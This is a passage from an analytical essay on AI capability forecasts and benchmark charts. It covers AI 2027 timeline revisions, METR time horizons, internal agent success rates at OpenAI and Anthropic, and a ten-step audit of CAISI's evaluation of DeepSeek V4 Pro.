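AI Futures Project's replacement model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumed smaller gains from AI assistance before that point. This shift came mostly from changed assumptions and was much larger than the nine-month bug. The new milestone is the *Automated Coder*, which a company would value more than its entire human software staff. Lifland considers it similar to the superhuman coder but somewhat easier to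 reach.

The forecasts soon became earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped relying on time horizons alone. They wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement about superexponential growth leads to vastly different dates. The physicist had raised the problem with superexponential growth in 2025.

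Their preferred measure became *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If uplift is now *U*, the gain above 1 doubles every *D* months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*\*, then the wait is

$$t = D\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's values of *U* = 2, *D* = 5 months and *U*\* = 20 give 21 months, or May 2028. The formula has no date at which uplift becomes infinite, but the result depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure.

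| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis for the figure | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, probably biased downward | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic employees' own estimates, April 2026 | September 2027 |

The third measure was the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The forecasters extended that relationship to the revenue they would expect at full coding automation. They acknowledged that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

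Kokotajlo found it encouraging that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him similar dates, but he had chosen the parameters for all three himself. In a footnote, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges possible unconscious bias towards existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before he set his own uplift inputs. The agreement between Kokotajlo's three dates is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. The three forecasters' overall medians still ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland), with Halstead's at January 2029.

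The August update also removed an approximation that would have made forecasts too early. The model had been calibrated as if humans alone produced today's progress, with AI assistance then added on top.

The latest forecast changed much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) responded to METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. All the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher*, which could replace a company's human researchers, in 2027. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

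The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. It matches 2 raised to the power of 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and about 1.5 for the 1.63-fold acceleration that dprkay found in the chart.

To update the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. In these, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. This method discards more than 96% of even Kokotajlo's simulations and relies on the rest, but having to discard so many suggests that the model itself is wrong. The forecasters looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. Their forecast also draws on simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

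Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and does not show that an AI which excels at this research could quickly learn to outperform experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect. This is a good objection to the 35–65% forecast, but it does not affect the forecast for a superhuman researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the 2027 chance of such a researcher at somewhat under 50%.

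### Code, argument and accuracy

The code, the argument and the forecast's accuracy have to be judged separately. Correcting the speed-up formula would still have left the 10% reduction unjustified. A forecast can also come true despite both faults if other errors offset them or the forecaster's intuition was good. Lifland's overall median of 2030 was later than his models' medians because he had allowed for unknown mistakes. In August 2026, he thought 2030 still looked more accurate than his preferred model's date of December 2028.

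Accuracy also depends on which prediction one checks. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, but their medians were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the project raised to 70–90% in August. Both figures grade the scenario rather than the simulation code.

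Even knowing when a superhuman coder arrives would tell us little about the disputed curve. Lifland's updated models gave a 25–40% chance that one would arrive by the end of 2027, or somewhat more than 10% without the superexponential assumption. An arrival by then would therefore favour the assumption by a likelihood ratio of less than four to one, and no arrival would count against it by less than 1.5 to one.

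## Comparing charts with later results and workplace data

Readers can test a capability chart against outside evidence by checking whether later models match its trend line and by comparing it with AI's performance in real jobs. In 2026 the two tests seemed to give opposite results. Progress on benchmarks exceeded most forecasts, while figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggested that AI agents working alone could reliably finish only very short tasks.

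### Cotra's forecast and its revision

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she raised the forecast to more than 100 hours on the kinds of software tasks in METR's suite. She doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to check the new forecast.

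METR added longer tasks in November, and Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week means 40 hours and the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 52 hours at the end of December. Cotra's January median would then be too low by a factor of 2.2, and her March figure too high by a factor of at least 1.9. At that pace, the horizon would not pass 100 hours until April 2027.

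So the revision may have replaced one error with another of similar size. The March forecast followed a surprising record, and record results tend to include measurement errors in the model's favor. METR's later checks gave estimates of 5 to 11 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and gave more weight to the tasks themselves, but the model had reliably solved only four of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

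A result of 52 hours would also lie above the 80th percentile of the January forecast. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should see this one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence about Cotra's judgment. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks between the forecast and the result and may not yet have measured the strongest models.

### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives a better test by comparing a larger set of forecasts, from several groups and himself, with about 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

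| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
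| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for the forecasts he got wrong. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal improvements. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark score that has barely moved may soon climb rapidly.

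Todd published the scorecard on 24 October, before several of the forecasts' deadlines, and this timing favours his conclusion. A result above 32% would immediately show that a forecast of 32% by December was too low, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until December. If ten forecasts are equally likely to turn out too low or too high, a check before their deadlines might already count three as too low, but it cannot count any as too high.

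Early scoring cannot explain the largest misses, though. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro passed Todd's forecasts a year before the deadline. His forecast of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 also looks more than three years too late.

Changes to the benchmarks could also have affected the score. The 94% on FrontierMath almost certainly comes from the corrected version that Epoch AI released in June 2026. If models could earn no points on the faulty problems, nobody could have scored above 58% on the original version, and a forecast of 97% would have been impossible to meet. But the 40% result at the end of 2025 came before the correction, so the correction can't explain why that result exceeded the 32% forecast.

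METR's horizon needs a similar check because METR enlarged its suite after Todd made his formal forecasts in August 2025. The newer suite raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% with no change in the model. If it raised 80% horizons by as much, the three hours reached in April would be about 1.9 hours on the old suite. At a doubling time of 131 days, models would have needed another 83 days to reach three hours on the old suite, still well before the end of the year.

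### Which questions go into a score

The choice of questions can affect a scorecard's results as much as the forecasters' skill does. Two of the six questions in the table concern mathematics, and two more concern coding or tasks that a program can score. Epoch AI found its evidence of acceleration in the same areas, where developers can train models by automatically checking their answers. A forecaster who failed to predict one faster trend would therefore get several of these questions wrong together, so those errors count for less than the same number of unrelated errors.

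Forecasters would have scored better on questions about the wider economy. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. A scorecard with ten questions about employment and two about mathematics could have supported the headline that forecasters understood AI well.

A forecast can overestimate progress on one measure and underestimate it on another. By the *AI 2027* project's own grading, the world has moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. But the scenario projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

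After these adjustments, Todd's main finding still holds for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. It is good evidence against assuming that the trend since 2024 must slow down, but much weaker evidence about work that computers can't easily mark.

### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's November update addressed some of that work. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and long tasks are part of the reason. METR counts something as one task only if people can't easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task.

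Few projects that last months meet this condition. Cotra suspects that a team could divide many of them into tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and the horizon would stop being a useful limit. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would.

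METR also tested models' judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR employees considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

News accounts of the first result don't quite agree. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America's two statements are consistent if a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still be of no use to its staff.

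Models have improved at designing evaluations, but the grades are only ordinal and can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The continued fast doubling on METR's chart therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and the judgment results provide no comparable rate.

### What OpenAI measured

Companies can also observe agents doing their employees' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes success rates for research tasks that its staff gave to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) repeats the main figures. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

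These rates are not directly comparable with METR's, because the two organisations define a task, its length and success differently.

| | METR's chart | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Self-contained, with clear instructions | Research work that staff chose to give to an agent |
| Length | Mostly the times of contractors new to the project, or estimates of them | Estimated human effort |
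| Success | Usually a scoring program's verdict | Estimated completion without human intervention |

METR found in earlier work that agents perform much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. A stricter definition of success can therefore shorten a horizon even if the model and the tasks stay the same.

The mix of tasks also affects the overall success rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. If staff delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents.

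The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, so better delegation may explain part of the gain. But as agents improve, staff may also trust them with harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

By Anthropic's internal measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings. A chart that put this 26% beside OpenAI's 46% would compare unrelated quantities.

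### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the company data to criticize METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it. He estimated the METR horizons of OpenAI's and Google's models from their ECI scores and compared them with 80% horizons based on each company's internal data. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

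The article's second comparison used the best model available from any company on 1 September. That model had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam said was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

The larger ratios are about four times the smaller ones, probably because they compare one company's workplace data with another company's model. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's workplace data with its own model.

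Naam's figure for OpenAI is roughly reproducible. The next table shows the results of fitting METR's logistic curve to the two published bands, treating tasks in the 2–4 hour band as 2.8 hours long and those in the 4–8 hour band as 5.7 hours long.

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
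| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The fitted 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. But the fitted value lies far below both bands, so it depends heavily on the slope between them. If the October success rate on the shorter band were 49% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 31 minutes. At 43%, it would be under six minutes. Success rates on tasks shorter than two hours would give a much more reliable estimate.

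The conversion from ECI to time horizon looks like a smaller problem. Estimates range from 3.8 to 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon. For a model 15 points above the last one with a reliable horizon, that difference changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about 1.9.

Naam's ratio of 33 implies an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model, assuming he used the same 12 minutes in both comparisons. METR's November results put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours. An 80% horizon is typically a fifth to a tenth as long, or four to eight hours. Naam's implied figure is within that range, so the conversion was about right if GPT-6 Astra or a similar model did the work at OpenAI.

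The human times are a more serious problem. METR's chart uses the time a task takes someone new to the project, and engineers who knew METR's own code worked 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a task estimated at 12 minutes might take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold. METR's comparison covered only a few issues in one codebase, so this range suggests how much the definition of human time could matter but can't be used to correct the gap.

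The same questions apply to Google's figure, which Naam takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Similar numbers from two companies are evidence for each other only if the companies estimate task lengths and judge success in similar ways.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. METR's November results largely resolve this objection for OpenAI's model, since the directly measured horizon is similar to the ECI-based one.

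Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This is a good objection to the ratios of 133 and 177, but a weak one to the ratios of 33 and 41. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures, so his conclusion covers only two companies.

The third objection is that employees sometimes give an agent work that nobody could complete as described, while METR screens its tasks for confusing instructions and faulty scoring. If impossible tasks make up 20% of the work, an agent must complete every feasible task to reach 80% success overall.

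The next table removes an assumed share of impossible tasks from OpenAI's October figures and refits the curve.

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4 hours 8 minutes | 44 minutes |

Even a fairly high share of impossible tasks would explain only a factor of about 2.7. Much of the gap would remain and might come from missing context, stricter standards or weak judgment. Missing context or stricter standards would make the charts easy to misread, while weak judgment would be a real limit on the models.

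### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap. A constant 33-fold gap would be a level error, which would delay a forecast date by about 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. But he argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, which would be a slope error.

OpenAI's two bands support this at 80% success but not at 50%. The fitted 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its long-term one of 6.5 months. The 80% horizon hardly grew because the fitted curve became flatter. Relative to where it started, success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones.

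Both rates are uncertain because the mix of tasks changed and a few months is too short to establish a trend. A critic who rejects six-month trends in METR's data should not rely on a four-month trend. Still, the data suggest that reliability in daily work is improving more slowly than the ability to finish long tasks some of the time.

This difference also reconciles statements that seem to conflict. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October curve to 24-hour tasks, or three working days, gives a success rate of about 17%, so an agent can complete some tasks of that length and still succeed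 on fewer than 80% of half-hour tasks.

Naam's title is an overstatement. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and expects horizons across valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A factor of 33 is smaller than that, at about one and a half orders of magnitude. *AI 2027*'s forecasters also allowed for the gap between METR's tasks and real work when they set the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Naam's evidence is strongest against people who ignore this gap and read a 40-hour horizon as a week of unsupervised work at a company.

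### A finding with most of its evidence withheld

METR's 5 November assessment combined a benchmark trend with evidence from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

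METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which gives an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would probably make 1.9 an overestimate, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

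If a chart includes only public models, a reader could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz finds this argument hard to maintain once the chart includes unreleased internal models, which outsiders cannot test.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check METR's finding that nothing visible would stop progress from accelerating further.

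METR's conclusion still has some value as testimony, and it deserves more trust than a company summary with no outside reviewer would. METR's staff saw the data, took no fee and kept the right to disclose whether important findings depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Testimony can't replace data when the evidence is ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same files, so METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is better to use than the single figure of 1.9. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this is an informed guess, since nobody ran a controlled experiment.

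METR's staff had seen the benchmark trend when they formed their overall judgment, so the judgment does not independently confirm the trend. Treating the two as separate evidence would count the trend twice.

An example from the same review shows how much a summary can leave out. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

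The wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public statement alone gave readers no reason to suspect this.

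## How to audit a chart step by step

Anyone can check much of a capability chart without running a model. Most of the ten steps below need only the publisher's page and a calculator. Recalculating the fitted scores takes code, and also data that the publisher may not have released.

| Step | Evidence to seek | Result that should lower confidence | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the exact claim | The sentence, unit and date that go with the chart | The text and the chart support different claims | Minutes |
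| 2. Trace each point to a source and configuration | A score table with model version, effort level, harness and budget | Points without a source, or estimates that look like measurements | Minutes for key points, hours for all |
| 3. Check that conditions match | The settings for each model in the comparison | One side had more tokens, tools or attempts | Minutes |
| 4. List missing models and benchmarks | Other trackers' lists and the publisher's earlier charts | A strong model or a whole field is absent without a stated rule | Minutes |
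| 5. Look for a changelog and past corrections | Dated notes on the chart and on its benchmarks | Unexplained edits, or known faults that the publisher ignores | Minutes |
| 6. Recompute from data and code | Results for each question, and the fitting code | The numbers do not come out, or no outsider can try | Code |
| 7. Redraw with other axes, windows and omitted points | The score table or full dataset | One reasonable change reverses the claim | Minutes for a rough test, code for a full one |
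| 8. Check what the error bars include | The method note | The bars leave out the largest source of doubt | Minutes |
| 9. Compare an independent measure | Another group's tests of similar models | A disagreement that definitions cannot explain | Minutes |
| 10. Judge whether any fault changes the conclusion | Each fault, converted into the unit of the claim | A likely fault is as large as the reported effect | Minutes |

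The worked example comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 1 May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation's best-known finding is that V4 Pro trails the frontier by about 8 months.

### Step 1: The exact claim

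CAISI's page contains two claims about an eight-month gap. The first is that V4 Pro performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. The second is that the best US models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. The second claim depends on the chart's trend lines, so a reader can accept the first and still doubt the second.

Other writers added a claim that is not in CAISI's text. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that the gap keeps widening according to CAISI, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, described the result the same way. tomwong001, in *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, read approximate values off the chart and found that the two lines rise at about the same rate.

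The unit used to measure a gap also matters. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) carried a headline warning of a gap of up to nine months. Both figures could be correct. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the best US model in CAISI's May results, each scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, so their score gap on that test is zero, however many months separate the models.

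### How CAISI turns answers into odds and months

CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory and applies it to individual tasks, whereas the ECI uses whole benchmark scores. If model *i* has ability *θ* and task *j* has difficulty *δ*, the chance of success is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)$$

Unlike the ECI's formula, this one has no separate slope for each benchmark. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, gave five fields equal weight (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and gave the benchmarks within each field equal weight. It then converted the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which

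$$\frac{\text{odds for model A}}{\text{odds for model B}}=10^{(s_A-s_B)/400}$$

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. (The chart's caption rounds the effect of 200 points to a threefold increase, which would give 12.5.) This does not mean GPT-5.5 is 14 times as capable, and the difference in success rates depends on the task.

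| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The ratio applies to a single task. On a whole benchmark it is usually smaller, because some tasks are easy for both models and others are hard for both. Calculated from the published percentages, the ratio is about 5 on a set of hacking challenges and only 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified. This gap also suggests that one number per model describes these results imperfectly.

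There are two ways to convert a score gap into a lag. The backward-looking method draws a horizontal line from V4 Pro's point back to the date when US models first reached that score. CAISI matches V4 Pro with GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, so the lag is 8.5 months.

The other method divides the vertical gap by the rate of progress, as with gaps on the ECI. CAISI does not print the slopes of its lines, so the rate has to be estimated. tomwong001 put DeepSeek's R1 at about 150 points in January 2025, which implies that Chinese models gained about 43 points a month from R1 to V4 Pro. At that rate, they would need almost 11 months to reach GPT-5.5's score. The estimate is rough, but it shows that "8 months behind" does not mean Chinese models will reach that score in 8 months.

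### Steps 2 to 4: Sources, settings and omissions

CAISI's table gives results for four models on nine benchmarks. It omits GPT-5, whose score determines the 8-month figure, so readers have to rely on the chart and CAISI's description of it for the match.

The page also does not list the other seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July with a similar chart, lists six older benchmarks used in the fit: Cybench, CVE-Bench, Breakpoint, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU. CAISI had used four of these in its earlier evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. If the May chart used all six, one benchmark is still unidentified.

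One of V4 Pro's nine scores, its 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, is partly an estimate, and the table clearly marks it as one. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only a subset of the benchmark's 285 hacking challenges and used the statistical model to infer the score.

The settings are better documented than the sources. V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at "max" reasoning effort, and GPT-5.5 ran at "xhigh". All models used the same simple harness on agentic tasks. The budget was one million weighted tokens for the hacking challenges and for PortBench, which CAISI built, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. The weighting counts output tokens in full and input tokens at a small fraction. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. That check makes a basic installation error unlikely but does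 not test the agentic setup, where V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5.

Brand and Lambert argue that each model should run in the harness it was trained for, with prompts to suit it, rather than in a common harness. OpenAI made a similar argument about ARC-AGI-3. As an example of what simple setups miss, Brand and Lambert cite the conversion of Bun, a software toolkit, from one programming language to another, which changed a million lines. But PortBench tests this kind of conversion, and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on it in the simple harness, so the example is less damaging to CAISI than it seems. A better harness would probably raise both models' scores, but nobody has published paired runs showing which would gain more.

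Refusals are another possible mismatch. In July, CAISI tested US models with external safety filters off so that blocked answers would not lower their scores. The May page does not say whether CAISI did the same for that comparison. If the filters were on, the US models' hacking scores may have been too low and the gap too small.

An auditor can check for missing models by comparing the chart with Epoch AI's list, which includes three strong Chinese models from the weeks before V4 Pro: GLM-5.1, Qwen 3.6 Max and Kimi K2.6. None is among the Chinese record-setters that tomwong001 read off the chart, but CAISI may have tested them and found them weaker. CAISI calls V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which is a narrower claim than calling it the most capable Chinese model. Omitting a model could change the estimate of China's lag but not the estimate of V4 Pro's lag.

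None of the nine benchmarks covers vision or work with long documents. Shortly before the evaluation, Lambert (2026) warned in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single "distance" between open and closed models hides which abilities it covers.

Later gaps in the record are harder to interpret. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a stronger Chinese model, but only for hacking ability. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, asked the Commerce Department to explain press reports that CAISI had been unable to publish some model assessments. If those reports are right, the published evaluations may not include everything CAISI found.

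### Steps 5 and 6: Corrections and recalculation

The page is marked "Updated May 2, 2026", one day after publication, with no description of the change. It may have been a spelling correction, but a reader who had copied a number on the first day would need to check it again.

The benchmarks used in a chart can have known faults. OpenAI found faulty tests and memorised solutions in SWE-Bench Verified and stopped recommending it, but CAISI later used it in both May and July. In the May evaluation, it is one of two software engineering benchmarks and has about a tenth of the total weight, so its faults alone are unlikely to change the result much.

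CAISI promised a fuller account of its method "in the near future". The July report gave some details, including its definition of a frontier model, but as of December, NIST's list of CAISI publications included no separate paper on the method. CAISI also has not released the answers to individual tasks or the fitting code. An outsider therefore cannot recompute the 800 or the 1,260, so the audit fails at this step.

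The V4 Pro page falls short of the standard CAISI has set itself. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide meant to support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of AI evaluations. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, describes the guide's three stages: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The V4 Pro page gives useful detail on how CAISI ran the tests, but too little for anyone to repeat the analysis.

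### Step 7: Other axes and fewer benchmarks

Matching V4 Pro to GPT-5, and so calculating the backward-looking lag, requires only a measure that ranks the models. The slopes, the 460-point gap and any claim that the gap is widening also depend on the spacing of the vertical axis.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. Brand and Lambert attribute the large gap to three of the nine benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. Readers can roughly test this objection with a calculator. The table shows the average percentage-point gaps in CAISI's published scores, weighting each remaining field equally.

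| Benchmarks included | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 20.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Without PortBench | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond | 15.3 | 6.1 |
| Without all three | 4.8 | 0.6 |

The three benchmarks together account for most of the gap, though none creates it alone. Without them, V4 Pro would be almost level with Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months before it. CAISI's weighting contributes to the gap because two of the three are the only tests in their fields among the nine. If CAISI's rule applies to these nine alone, the three have half of the total weight.

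The other six benchmarks are a poor replacement, though, because four of them are close to saturation. All four models scored at least 90% on the three mathematics tests, and the top three did so on GPQA-Diamond. The calculation therefore shows how much the 8-month figure depends on three tests, but not whether those tests are good.

Two of Brand and Lambert's complaints are minor. If V4 Pro's estimated hacking score were 39% instead of 32%, GPT-5.5's average lead would fall only from 20.0 to 18.6 points. CAISI also scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard, but it does so for every model. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* gives official scores of about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, while CAISI reports 63% and 79%. CAISI's scores are both about six points lower, so the gap between the two models is about the same.

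CAISI defends its use of these tests by arguing that developers have had less opportunity to train on them. It describes PortBench and its version of ARC-AGI-2 as held out and uncontaminated. PortBench is not public. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are "semi-private", meaning a few outside companies may have seen them. The hacking benchmark does not belong in this group because the July report calls it public. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them for their results, but it links to no dated record of that commitment.

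In July, NIST made the same argument for a wider testing programme. The programme withholds its datasets from developers to prevent contamination, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

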